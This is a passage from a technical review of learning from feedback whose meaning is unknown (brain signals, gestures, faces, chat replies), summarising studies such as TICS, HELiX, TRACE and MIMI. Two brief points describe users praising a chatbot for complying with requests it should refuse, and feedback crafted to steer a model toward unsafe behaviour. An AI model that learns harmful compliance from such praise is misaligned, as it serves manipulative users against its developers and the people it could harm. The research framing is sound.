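In practice, the learner has to estimate these probabilities from data. With a hard threshold, if it estimates 0.68 instead of 0.69, it records a success of the best action as 0. Zhang and colleagues replace the jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold with a ramp. The ramp starts at 0.48, halfway between the threshold and the highest probability their condition allows after a failure, and reaches 1 at 0.69. An estimate of 0.68 then gives a reward of 0.94, so small errors have small effects. The bound of order T^(2/3) on the learner's regret relies on this.

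The researchers prove this bound for two algorithms. One explores at random and then commits to a fixed policy. The other also starts by exploring, but it keeps learning afterwards, and the worse an action looks, the less often the algorithm tries it.

They tested both on handwritten digits with feedback that changed meaning from picture to picture. After a right answer, the learner saw the digit that follows the one in the picture. After a wrong answer, it saw the digit that comes before. A 4 therefore meant "right" if the picture showed a 3 and "wrong" if it showed a 5. Accuracy on new pictures, averaged over four runs, was as follows:

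| Algorithm | Hard threshold | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Explore, then commit | 72.6% | 75.9% |
| Keep learning | 89.4% | 90.3% |

Both algorithms learned to interpret feedback that has no meaning without its context. It is less clear how much the ramp helped, because it improved results by 3.3 points with one algorithm and 0.9 with the other, while results varied by up to 4.9 points between runs. The researchers also searched several settings for the threshold and the ramp's width. A learner in actual use would have no rewards for comparing these settings.

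In a second experiment, the learner had to choose one of five answers to a question and learn from the user's written reply. The 20,000 questions came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. One language model wrote a good answer to each question, and a much smaller one wrote four bad answers. The larger model then played the user, with instructions to sound satisfied with the good answer and dissatisfied with the others.

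The learner used the first 10,000 questions to learn how to interpret the replies and the rest to learn which answers to choose. Its average reward rose as it learned, and its estimate of the reward stayed below the true value, as the theory predicts. But the learner was built on a language model that could already read English, so the replies were much easier to interpret than the word codes in the Covertype simulation. The quality gap between the models also made the good answers unusually easy to recognise.

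### When the reaction comes only at the end

In their 2026 work on feedback after several steps, Zhang and colleagues extend the method by considering the state where the last action is taken. Their learner first practises reaching each final state and drops those it can rarely reach. Then it goes to each remaining state many times, takes a random last action and records the reaction. It then trains a classifier for each state to predict that action from the user and the reaction.

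If the reaction changes the probabilities of the actions, the learner decodes the reward with the ramp. If all the actions remain equally likely, it infers that they all earn the same reward in this state and uses the value *c* supplied by the designer. The transition between the two cases is gradual, so small errors in the probabilities don't cause sudden jumps in the reward. The regret bound grows as T^(3/4) rather than T^(2/3) because the learner needs practice to reach the final states.

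The researchers first tested this on a simulated problem with three steps and five actions. At each of the first two steps, one action kept the learner on a good path 90% of the time, and each of the others took it off the path 90% of the time. At the end of the good path, the first action earned the reward 90% of the time. Once off the path, the learner could neither return nor earn anything. The best possible average reward is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

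Seventy percent of users sent a 1 for success and a 0 for failure, and the rest did the reverse. After 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the learner averaged about 0.7.

The researchers told the learner that *c*, the reward in the bad final state, was 0. If they had set *c* to 1, the learner would have left the good path on purpose, because the bad state would have looked better than the good one, where even the best action earned only 0.9 on average.

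The second test used about 3,700 requests to book restaurants or cinema tickets. The learner first chose one of three clarifying questions and then one of five bookings. It acted at random for the first 500 requests and learned its policy on the remaining 3,200, reaching an average reward of 0.95 out of 1.

The requests, the right questions and the right bookings came from existing collections of dialogues. The language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the wrong options, the users' answers to the questions and their final reactions. Its instructions specified whether the user was satisfied, so none of the dissatisfaction in the test came from real customers.

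The regret guarantee doesn't cover this test. The state was the entire conversation so far, so the learner couldn't practise reaching every final state, and the researchers skipped that stage. The theory also assumes that the user doesn't influence which state follows an action, but in a conversation the next state includes the user's answer. The learner's program for interpreting the reactions also started from the same Qwen model that had generated them, so it had to learn how reactions related to bookings, but not the language they were written in.

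## How much does some prior knowledge of the signals help?

Zhang and colleagues' booking assistant could already read English when it started. Other learners may start with knowledge of a few of the teacher's words, a second source of information about the task, or a decoder trained elsewhere.

Prior knowledge of the signals can save the learner time on a question that the data would have settled anyway. It can also decide between two explanations that fit the data equally well. A false belief is much more harmful in the second case, because no amount of data will correct it. In the first case, more data will correct it as long as the learner doesn't treat it as certain.

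### A few known words

The system that Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer built in 2011 started with the meanings of some of its teacher's signs and had to learn the others. It used the known signs to narrow down the possible tasks, and the remaining tasks to infer what a new sign probably meant. Suppose a robot is given the meanings of "yes" and "no", and its teacher also says "super". If "super" keeps following moves that are right for every remaining task, it probably means "correct", and the robot can then use it as further evidence about the task. In simulations, the system learned its task from noisy feedback without being given the meaning of every word, and it needed less training when it chose informative actions.

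One known word is enough to separate the two goals in the corridor. If the robot moves left and hears "yes", the goal is probably on the left.

Suppose the robot starts out 95% sure that "yes" means "correct", but this teacher uses it for "wrong". In the T-shaped world, the robot can discover this because moves down the trunk are wrong whichever goal the teacher wants, so this teacher usually answers them with "yes". If the teacher misjudges one move in ten, each such answer is nine times as likely if "yes" means "wrong". Two of these answers move the odds from 19 to 1 in favour of "correct" to more than 4 to 1 against. In the corridor, the odds stay at 19 to 1 forever, because any history that fits one goal fits the other equally well with the meanings swapped. The robot therefore goes to the wrong end and learns the opposite meanings for the teacher's other words.

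### A reward the robot can already read

In Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani's *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (2020), a robot learns which actions are right from either a programmed reward or a person's judgements, such as nods and shakes of the head, whose meaning it already knows. It also sees hand gestures that each stand for an action, such as picking up an object with the left hand, but it doesn't know which gesture stands for which action.

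The robot could learn the task without the gestures, but it would have to try actions separately in every state. If the teacher makes the same gesture in 20 states, the same action is right in all 20, so what the robot learns in one applies to the other 19.

The architecture is called TICS, after its four parts (task, instruction, contingency and shaping):

1. The Task Model learns from the rewards which action is best in each state. It keeps a score for every action and raises the score when the action turns out better than expected.
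2. The Contingency Model counts how often the robot has seen each gesture in each state. It treats the most frequent one as the instruction for that state, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat it on every visit.
3. The Instruction Model keeps a score for every combination of gesture and action. When the Task Model changes an action's score in some state, the Instruction Model makes the same change for the gesture that belongs to that state.
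4. The Shaping Component chooses the action. It measures each model's confidence by the gap between the probabilities of its best and second-best actions, then follows the more confident model.

A robot with 864 states and nine actions would normally have to learn 7,776 scores. With nine gestures, it needs 81 scores for what the gestures mean and one gesture for each state, a total of 945 items.

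Najar and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated sessions on each of two tasks, sorting objects and finding a way through a maze. The table shows the number of steps by which the robot had learned the task in 99% of the successful sessions. "Judgements" means that a simulated teacher judged every action in a way the robot could read.

| What the robot learned from | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2,476 | 25,000 |
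| Reward and unknown gestures | 1,298 | 3,011 |
| Judgements | 503 | 393 |
| Judgements and unknown gestures | 103 | 39 |

With the reward alone, 716 of the 1,000 sorting sessions never found the shortest solution, although they came within one step of it.

Random errors in the judgements did surprisingly little damage when the robot could also use gestures. With 30% of the judgements wrong, it needed 5,681 steps to learn the maze without gestures, but only 135 with them. This is probably because the robot pools the judgements from every state in which a gesture occurs, so the errors average out. When 50% of the judgements were wrong, they carried no information and the robot failed to learn. The robot also tolerated an error rate of up to about 30% in the gestures.

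Gestures could hinder learning even when the reward was correct. Some squares of the maze had two equally good moves. The teacher always preferred one of them, but a robot learning from the reward sometimes settled on the other. It then attached the teacher's gesture to the wrong move and applied this reading wherever the gesture occurred. When the teacher gave gestures in only half of the squares, the robot needed up to 67,000 steps, far more than without gestures. When the teacher gave them in a tenth of the squares, the robot never learned the maze in 219 of the 1,000 sessions. The gestures did not cause this problem in a simpler maze with one best move per square. Adding judgements to the reward also solved the problem, because the teacher could then correct the misreading.

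A consistently wrong reward would be worse. If a program rewarded the robot for putting every object on the wrong side, the robot would learn that the gesture for "left" means "right". The gestures would not reveal the error, because the swapped meanings would fit the swapped task in every state. TICS avoids having to infer the task and the gestures' meanings from each other by treating the reward as correct, so it cannot check the reward against the gestures.

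The researchers also tried TICS on a real robot that sorted objects on a table. In the harder version of the task, which had 864 states, the robot learned the task within 24 minutes with gestures, but hadn't fully learned it after an hour without them. Gestures also reduced the average number of teaching signals per session from 466 to 215. But there were only four sessions per condition, and Najar was the teacher in all of them. He knew how the robot learned, and a screen on its head showed him which gesture it had stored for the current state. People who had never seen the system would probably teach it less efficiently.

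### A decoder from another task

In TICS, the known reward and the unknown signals belong to the same task. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to interpret people's faces on one task and then used it on another.

Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care and the researchers knew what each event was worth to them. The researchers didn't tell them that their reactions would teach the taxi anything. A neural network then learned to predict the reward from their face and head movements around each event. Its input included nothing about the taxi or the map, so the researchers could use it elsewhere.

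Even people found the faces hard to read. Each of the six researchers watched recordings in which coloured masks hid what the objects were, and tried to rank the three kinds of event from the reactions alone. Their agreement with the true order averaged 0.21 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and −1 is the reverse order. The network did better than chance on recordings it hadn't seen, although these showed the same people as the recordings it was trained on.

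For the second task, 14 of the participants watched a robot arm sort rubbish for recycling. Cui and colleagues trained a version of the network on the taxi recordings to distinguish only good events from bad ones, then used it to rank eight different movements of the arm. Averaged over all the participants, its ranking agreed with the true one at 0.70. This is evidence that a reading of faces can carry over between tasks, but it doesn't show whether one can carry over between people. In a small live test with ten people whose faces the network had not been trained on, a taxi adapted to each person's reactions. It earned more than a taxi that drove at random in nine of the ten cases.

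Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. If an observer finds crashes funny and the network treats every smile as approval, the taxi will learn to hit cars. Since the network's only input is the face, it can't use events on the road to correct its interpretation of this observer's smiles. A learner that also scored consistency might correct it, for example by detecting that the smiles fit no sensible task.

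### A decoder from other people

With brain signals, prior knowledge usually comes from labelled recordings of other people. The spellers of Kim and Kim and of Behboodi and colleagues both relied on a decoder trained on such recordings to read every letter.

A self-calibrating learner could use a much less accurate borrowed decoder. Suppose the learner has 100 signals, and two mirrored goals fit them equally well. A decoder that reads each signal correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors, would be poor for spelling, but the goal whose labels it agrees with more often will be the right one about 97% of the time. The decoder only has to be better than chance, because the learner can get the remaining information from the signals themselves.

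However, the 60% may be an average over people. If the decoder is right only 40% of the time for a particular person, the same rule will choose the inverted reading about 97% of the time, and more signals will make this mistake more likely. For this use, a decoder's average accuracy matters less than the number of people for whom it is worse than chance, which readers can't learn from studies that report only averages.

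### Language models as readers

A language model already has an interpretation of words, learned from a vast amount of text. Xu and colleagues describe mathematically what a learner can do with such an interpretation, in a paper that first appeared as *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*.

Their learner considers hypotheses written as text, for example "the user enjoys fantasy films made in this century". It knows what reward each hypothesis implies for every action, but not which hypothesis is true. It also has a verifier, which takes an action *a*, the feedback *o* and a hypothesis η, and returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if the feedback is consistent with the hypothesis. The verifier serves as a decoder, but the learner has it from the start.

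Xu and colleagues allow the verifier to make mistakes but assume that its errors are unbiased, meaning that for every action the true hypothesis has the lowest loss on average. Under this and their other assumptions, they prove that the regret of their algorithm, HELiX, grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. HELiX discards hypotheses whose average loss is too far above the lowest. If the remaining hypotheses agree on a best action, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them.

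Being able to read the feedback can help greatly. Suppose the learner has to find a five-step solution, with ten options for each step. Ignoring constants, Xu and colleagues' measure of difficulty is 100,000 if the feedback shows only whether the whole solution is right, 50 if it identifies the first mistake, and 5 if it also corrects that mistake.

A biased verifier would undo all this. Suppose a user writes "wicked" about the horror films they love, and the verifier treats the word as a complaint. The hypothesis that this user loves horror then gets a high loss after every film they enjoy. More feedback widens the gap between this hypothesis and the others, and once HELiX discards the true hypothesis, it never restores it. Xu and colleagues prove that small verifier errors are tolerable, but their proof doesn't cover a word that one user consistently uses in an unexpected way, because the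 resulting error isn't small.

Xu and colleagues also implemented HELiX with a language model. The model proposes hypotheses that fit the feedback, and so acts as the verifier without giving explicit losses. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, this method did better than having the model think of one hypothesis and act on it. However, the feedback came from the games themselves, in wording that was hard to misunderstand. Xu and colleagues leave open whether current language models have the abilities the method needs, such as proposing hypotheses that are varied and faithful to what has happened so far.

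### Testing a reading before relying on it

A learner can guard against misreading a remark by treating its interpretation as a guess. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, do this for users who have several requirements in mind. If a user turns down a film with "I wanted something from the 90s", their algorithm, TRACE, proposes the requirement "made in the 1990s". It then recommends films that meet this requirement and all those it has already accepted. TRACE drops the new requirement if a reply contradicts these requirements, and accepts it if no reply does so after a set number of tests, usually five for films.

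Repetition makes this effective. If each test has a 40% chance of contradicting a false requirement, the requirement passes five tests only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

To see what misreadings do, Li and colleagues replaced some of the requirements that the learner extracted from a simulated user's remarks with false ones of the same kind, such as the wrong decade. They compared TRACE with methods that accepted every requirement at once:

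| Share of false readings | TRACE | Best method without tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

The figures are the shares of runs that ended with a successful recommendation. TRACE is already far ahead in the first row, so misreadings are not the only reason it does better. Still, with half of the readings false, TRACE kept two-thirds of its original success rate, while the other method kept about one-third.

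Each test uses up some of the user's patience because it adds another list of films. With one test per requirement, TRACE succeeded 65% of the time after an average of 4.4 rounds of feedback. When Li and colleagues allowed 20 recommendations in total, three tests per requirement worked slightly better than five (78% against 73%), because five left too few recommendations to find the other requirements.

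TRACE also relies on recognising when a reply contradicts a requirement, and it never tests this reading. In the experiment with false readings, fixed rules recognised contradictions reliably. When Li and colleagues replaced the rules with a language model in a version of TRACE that uses only such contradictions, the share of runs that produced a successful recommendation at any point fell from 57% to 21%. A learner can therefore tolerate many wrong guesses about what a user wants, but it needs a reliable way to detect the user's objections.

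### Follow-ups and rephrasing

Users of chatbots and voice assistants rarely set out to teach. They rephrase a request, complain, say thank you or ask for something else. Developers have long tried to use such reactions by assigning them meanings in advance. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) treats interrupting a voice assistant as a sign of dissatisfaction, and rephrasing a request as a clarification. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) uses what people do later in a conversation as a rough measure of the quality of the chatbot's reply. These rules fail whenever a reaction has another cause, for example when someone interrupts because they have already heard what they needed.

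A language model can use the whole conversation instead. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that people express approval and annoyance in similar ways whatever the task. A model may therefore be able to detect its own failure even when it doesn't understand the task.

The researchers tested this with a game in which a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes. The person describes three to five of them, and the model has to select exactly those. Afterwards, the original version of the model rereads each conversation and judges from the person's later messages whether each selection was right. They then retrain the playing model on the selections that seem to have pleased the person.

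After six rounds of play and retraining, the model's success rate had risen from 31% to 82%, while pairs of people solved every game. Part of the model's improvement could have come from people getting better at describing shapes, so the researchers also brought back the untrained model for the last round. It won 33% of its games, so almost all of the improvement came from the training.

The model's readings of the feedback were far from perfect, but most of the errors were fairly harmless. When the model judged that a person was pleased, human annotators found that the person was displeased less than 10% of the time. It more often missed approval, which left it with fewer training examples but didn't teach it anything false. Also training on the negative reactions made the results worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that a "no" is much less informative than a "yes" here because it rules out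 only one of a great many selections.

The instructions for the reading model listed moving on to the next stage as a typical sign of approval. That assumption suits this game particularly well, because someone who needs every shape to be right has good reason to correct a mistake before going on. In an ordinary conversation, though, people may change the subject because they have given up.

### Do real conversations give a usable signal?

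Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that reactions are much harder to read in everyday use. They labeled by hand all the feedback in 108 chatbot conversations, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, do the same. Only 61% of the messages it picked out were feedback, and it found only 36% of the actual feedback. Newer models may well do better, but the human labelers also sometimes disagreed with one another, so some messages are ambiguous.

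A learner can interpret a signal correctly and still learn the wrong behaviour from it. Liu and colleagues noticed that many users praised a chatbot when it complied with a request it should have refused, some of them to encourage it to go further. A learner that reads "great job" as approval has understood the words and probably the user's mood, but training on that praise would reward the chatbot for complying when it should refuse. Interpreting the praise better would not help, because the user and the developer want different things.

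To test whether complaints are useful for training, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and then trained smaller models on the rewritten answers. With conversations from the WildChat collection, showing the complaint raised one model's score on a set of short questions from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10. On longer and more complex requests, it lowered the same model's score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 the model scored before any training.

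Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be of much use. They argue that the feedback does help, but that the language models which grade the results often fail to see it. They planted errors in good answers and wrote suitable feedback, and also collected real complaints from users. Two models then had to improve the answers. The table shows how often they fixed the problem:

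| | Without the feedback | With the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

They then took the cases where only the answer written with the feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model to judge which of the two answers was better. When the complaints were real and the larger model improved the answers, the judge chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time. Liu and colleagues' data fit this account. Their grading model preferred answers written with the complaint in 48% of comparisons when it was given the complaint, but in only 19% when it wasn't.

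The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints. In both cases a language model judged whether an answer had fixed the problem. Its judgments matched those of human annotators closely for planted errors (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but only weakly for real complaints (0.24). The test on real complaints also favours answers written with the feedback, because the same complaint is used both to improve the answer and to judge it.

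Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard about half of the real complaints, because a model judged that they wouldn't apply to other users asking the same question. Their example is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A language model will understand this correction, but if a developer trained on it without knowing whom it applied to, the chatbot would start giving everyone vegan recipes.

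### Learning without naming the feedback

The studies above all at some point sort reactions into categories, such as approval and complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the change in a model's answer once it has seen how the user reacted.

Let *x* be the conversation up to the answer, *y* the answer and *o* the user's next message. For each word or word fragment yᵢ, the method compares two probabilities:

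Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier words) ].

The model π is the same in both cases, but in the first it has the user's next message as a hint. If the hint makes a word less likely, Aᵢ is negative and training reduces the word's probability. In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects to the extra words. With that objection as a hint, the words after "YES" become less likely. If the probability of one of them falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its Aᵢ is log(0.25), or about −1.4.

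Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every test, rising from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness, for example. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on that test but lost about 1 point on difficult mathematics and programming questions. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a random sample of conversations instead, it gained 1.4 points in helpfulness rather than 2.6, and its score on the difficult questions fell slightly.

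The model learns almost nothing from irrelevant messages. If a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27 × 4?", the hint hardly changes the probabilities. But the method doesn't protect against misunderstandings. The same model interprets the feedback and learns from it, so if it takes a sarcastic "perfect, thanks" literally, it will strengthen the answer that annoyed the user. The researchers think this is also why weaker models benefit less. They add that the method can't distinguish sincere feedback from a deliberate attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

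### When users don't reply

A language model has nothing to read when the teacher stays silent. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with 20,000 conversations but had to leave out about 6,000 that consisted of only one request and one answer. Chen and colleagues likewise dropped the last selection in every game, because no message followed it.

Leaving out conversations where the user doesn't reply can distort what a model learns. A user may leave because the answer was perfect or because they have given up on getting a good one. The remaining conversations come from people who were dissatisfied but patient enough to try again, or who wanted something further. A model trained only on these conversations learns little about answers that worked at once or drove people away.

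The older methods can help here because they can be used without knowing what a reaction means. Maghakian and colleagues' image recommender treated doing nothing as one more reaction. A chatbot could treat leaving the same way and check which kinds of answer make a particular user more likely to leave. It would need many conversations with that user, or with others who leave for the same reasons, and some indication of whether leaving is a good or bad sign.

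## What if the teacher changes or adapts?

Nearly all the methods so far assume that a signal keeps its meaning. If the meaning changes, the learner may not notice, because the change can look exactly like a different task.

Suppose a teacher in the five-by-five grid wants the cursor to reach the top-left corner and uses signal A for "correct" and signal B for "wrong". At first the cursor moves only up and down. The teacher then swaps the two signals, and afterwards the cursor moves only left and right. A vertical move that is correct for one top corner is also correct for the other, but a horizontal move that is correct for one is wrong for the other. All the signals are therefore consistent with the top-right corner being the target and A always meaning "correct", so the learner goes to the wrong corner without seeing a contradiction.

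The learner would detect the swap if it displayed the goal-reached rings in the middle of the grid. That display is wrong whichever of the two corners is the goal, so a teacher who still used A for "correct" would answer with B, but this teacher answers with A. The actions that separate mirror-image goals can therefore also reveal a changed meaning, as long as the learner keeps repeating them after it has settled on a decoder.

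### Drift

Brain signals change even when the teacher tries to be consistent, because electrodes lose contact and people get tired. Errors evoke a stronger response when they are rare, so the response should also grow as the learner improves. This growth probably helps, because it makes "wrong" easier to tell from "correct".

Drift is more harmful when it coincides with a change in what the learner does. Suppose the cursor mostly moves up for 100 steps and mostly down for the next 100, while the electrodes slowly dry out. The early signals then differ from the late ones even when they mean the same thing. If the learner assumes the goal is at the top of the grid, it labels most of the early signals "correct" and most of the late ones "wrong", so a decoder can predict the labels from the drift alone. The assumed goal then looks consistent with the signals even if the teacher wants something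 else. Mixing upward and downward moves throughout the session would prevent this.

Interaction-grounded learning has a similar weakness. The 2021 objective of Xie and colleagues takes the decoded reward of the learner's policy and subtracts the decoded reward of random actions. If the learner tries random actions one week and its policy the next, a user who has become friendlier by then will make the policy look better than it is.

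One remedy is to give old signals less weight. Suppose each signal loses 1% of its weight whenever a new one arrives. If the teacher swaps the meanings late in a long session, the signals from before the swap outweigh the later ones for another 69 steps, or about three and a half minutes at the pace of the grid experiments. With a 5% loss, they do so for only 14 steps, but the combined weight of all the signals never exceeds that of 20 new ones. That is far too few to estimate a distribution over the 34 numbers in an EEG signal.

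### Teachers react to the learner

People also change their signals in response to what the learner does. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, found that a robot's feedback shapes how people demonstrate actions to it. Fischer, Lohan and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of different kinds of robot feedback*, found that tutors adjusted their behaviour to a robot that responded to their social behaviour, but not to one that tracked the objects they presented.

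Teachers may also misjudge what the learner needs. People often find it hard to tell from a program's behaviour how it is learning, and this can lead them to give worse feedback, according to *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025).

An early mistake can affect the data the learner receives afterwards. If a robot misreads "yes" and moves a cube to the wrong place, its teacher may conclude that the robot doesn't know the word and switch to "good". The robot then has two words for one meaning and fewer examples of each, so it is more likely to misread the next comment.

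The teacher may change abruptly. In the thesis *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, van Zoelen argues that when people and machines learn together, their mutual adaptation consists of stable strategies and sudden changes rather than gradual ones. If so, methods that track slow drift will be poorly suited to a teacher who suddenly tries something else.

### People who share no code

Several experiments have put a person in the learner's place. In *Bottom-Up Learning of Feedback in a Categorization Task*, Griffiths, Nolfi and colleagues (2012) asked 20 people to work out how to handle 16 objects on a screen. Each object belonged to one of four categories, which determined whether to place it on the left or the right and whether to shake it horizontally or vertically. Five tutors, who knew the categories, sat in another room and could communicate only through six symbols, whose meanings the learners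 did not know.

In *Studying the Co-Construction of Interaction Protocols in Collaborative Tasks with Humans*, Vollmer, Grizou and colleagues (2014) report that tutors mostly used the symbols for "yes", "no" and concrete instructions such as "place" and "shake". Learners who ignored fewer symbols did better. Negative feedback was the least common kind, and learners who received more of it failed more often, perhaps only because tutors corrected struggling learners more. The study focused on the tutors' instructions, and the learners could also have solved the task by trial and error, so it is weak evidence of how well people decode unknown symbols.

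Vollmer and colleagues' own experiment made communication necessary. One player, the architect, had a picture of a flat structure made of toy blocks. The other, the builder, sat in another room with 12 blocks and no picture. The architect could see the builder's table from above and had ten buttons, each showing a different symbol on the builder's screen. The architect didn't know what the symbols looked like. There was no score, and the builder decided when the structure was finished.

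Eleven pairs of people played, and seven of the pairs swapped roles and played again. The architect broke the rules in one game, and 13 of the other 17 ended with the right structure. Games took 18 minutes on average and ranged from 7 to 45.

In the first four minutes of one successful game, the architect kept changing what the buttons meant, and the builder's interpretations didn't match. The architect then pressed all the buttons at once, apparently to suggest starting again, and from then on used one button for "yes" and another for "no". The builder didn't fully understand these meanings until the twelfth minute. At the end, the architect pressed all the buttons again, this time to say that the structure was complete, and the builder understood immediately. A learner that assumed fixed meanings would have had to reconcile the first four minutes with the rest, and read the last signal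 as a request to start again.

Players agreed on an average of 3.6 signals in successful games, mostly "yes", "no" and "finished", and 1.3 in failed games. They had first considered many more meanings, including colours, sizes and positions, which architects considered more often than builders. In their 2014 work on unlabelled instructions, Grizou and colleagues assume that the person and the machine have the same expectations about which meanings are possible. These players had different expectations, at least at first, but they ended up with the simple judgements that the EEG experiments use.

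The number of blocks a builder presented at a time also seems to have mattered. Builders who presented one block at a time succeeded in 13 of 14 games, while the three who presented several at once all failed. A symbol that follows a single block probably refers to that block, but if it follows five, the builder can't tell which one the architect means. However, the builders chose their own strategies, so those who presented one block at a time may have been better players.

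The one failure among these 14 games came from a misplaced block that the architect didn't point out at the time. When the structure was almost complete, the architect used a new signal to draw attention to the block. The builder took the signal to mean "finished" and ended the game.

Some players changed a button's meaning, including by swapping "yes" and "no", when they noticed that their partner understood it differently. Others insisted on their own meanings. Adapting works best when only one player does it, because if both swap "yes" and "no" at the same time, they still disagree. If each player swaps with a probability of one half, they agree after one round only half of the time, whereas if one always adapts and the other never does, they agree after one round every time. A learner that revises its decoder while its teacher revises the signals faces the same difficulty.

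### Teaching a computer a private language

In *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) studied this adjustment with a computer as the learner. In their game, SHRDLURN, the player sees stacks of coloured blocks and a goal arrangement that is hidden from the computer. The player types a command in any language, real or invented. The computer starts with no vocabulary. It lists the arrangements it could produce, most likely first, and the player scrolls down to the intended one and selects it.

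The selection has a known meaning, so the computer has an easier problem than a self-calibrating interface. It still has to work out what the words mean, because different actions can have the same result. For example, if the only red block is on the far left, "remove red" could also mean "remove the leftmost block".

Wang and colleagues paid 100 people to complete 50 tasks each, and the computer started from nothing with every player. The players typed 10,223 commands. Twenty-two players never taught the computer a real language. They typed random words or single letters and found the right arrangement by scrolling through a list. They scrolled past an average of 21.6 places per command, compared with 7.4 for the other players.

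Most players used English, but one used Polish and five players invented languages that were more precise and consistent than English. Many players adapted to the computer by becoming briefer, more exact or more consistent. One changed from "Remove the red ones" to "Remove red". Another used "the" in each of the first 20 commands and never in the last 75. A change like this makes the later commands easier to learn, but it also makes the early ones a poorer guide to what the player will type next.

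The researchers also tested a version of the computer that assumes a cooperative teacher will use different words for different actions. After one example of "remove red", the ordinary version tends to remove red blocks again when the player types "remove cyan", because "remove" has appeared only with that action. In the paper's worked example, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "remove cyan" meaning that red blocks should be removed. But a player who wanted to remove red blocks would probably have repeated "remove red". Taking this into account lowers the probability to 0.24.

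Assuming that a teacher cooperates is useful only if the teacher does cooperate. For the ten most successful players, this assumption raised the share of commands for which the computer's first suggestion was right from 48.6% to 52.8%. For all 100 players, the share rose only from 33.3% to 33.8%, and for some of the less consistent players it fell.

### Rewarding an interface for what commands reveal

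The method in *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) needs neither known signals nor a list of tasks. A person gives commands, such as hand gestures, and an interface turns them into movements of a cursor or a robot. The interface isn't told what the person wants, and no one judges its actions. The method assumes that people give regular commands when an interface is intuitive and try things at random when it is confusing.

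Let *x* be the command, *s* the situation before it and s′ the situation after it. The interface receives as its reward the mutual information

I(x; s, s′) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large if the person uses many different commands. The second is small if the change from *s* to *s′* reveals which command the person gave. The method, MIMI, starts with a random interface, lets the person use it for ten attempts, estimates the information and chooses another interface to try.

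Twelve people tested MIMI by steering a cursor to targets with a mouse. The interface rotated their movements by an angle they didn't know. Each person used five random angles and up to 30 angles chosen by MIMI. In less than half an hour, MIMI found angles that let people reach the targets much faster than random ones did. Participants rated their agreement that the system had improved over time at 5.8 out of 7 with MIMI and 3.3 with the random angles. Their sense of being in control did not differ significantly between the two.

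MIMI tended to settle on either no rotation or a 180-degree rotation, which moves the cursor in the opposite direction to the mouse. Two participants commented that 180-degree rotations were easier to handle than 90-degree ones.

The researchers also calculated the score for 540,000 steps of data from earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played a landing game. In four of the five datasets, interfaces with higher scores generally worked better for their users. The average correlation was 0.43.

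In one version of the landing game, the correlation was at first strongly negative. An assistant prevented crashes by overriding many of the player's commands, so the commands were a poor guide to what happened next, even though they had more influence on how the game ended. The correlation became positive when the researchers instead measured how much information the commands gave about the end of the game. But they found this by comparing the scores with the true results, which an interface in actual use wouldn't have. They acknowledge that someone has to know in advance how soon a command should take effect.

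### Why an inverted mouse scores as well

Suppose a person wants to move a cursor left half of the time and right half of the time, and has one key for each direction:

| Interface | What the person does | Information | Moves in the wanted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | presses the key for the wanted direction | 1 bit | 100% |
| Inverted | presses the key for the wanted direction | 1 bit | 0% |
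| Inverted | has adapted and presses the opposite key | 1 bit | 100% |
| Moves at random | presses either key | 0 bits | 50% |

In the first three rows, each movement reveals which key the person pressed, so all three provide the same information. Until the person adapts, the inverted interface is worse than one that ignores the keys.

Mutual information doesn't change when labels are replaced one-to-one. With four keys and four directions, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign a direction to each key. Only 24 of them give every key its own direction, and if the person uses the keys equally often, all 24 have the maximum mutual information of 2 bits. Maximising mutual information therefore excludes the other 232 assignments, but the person must still learn whichever of the 24 the interface selects.

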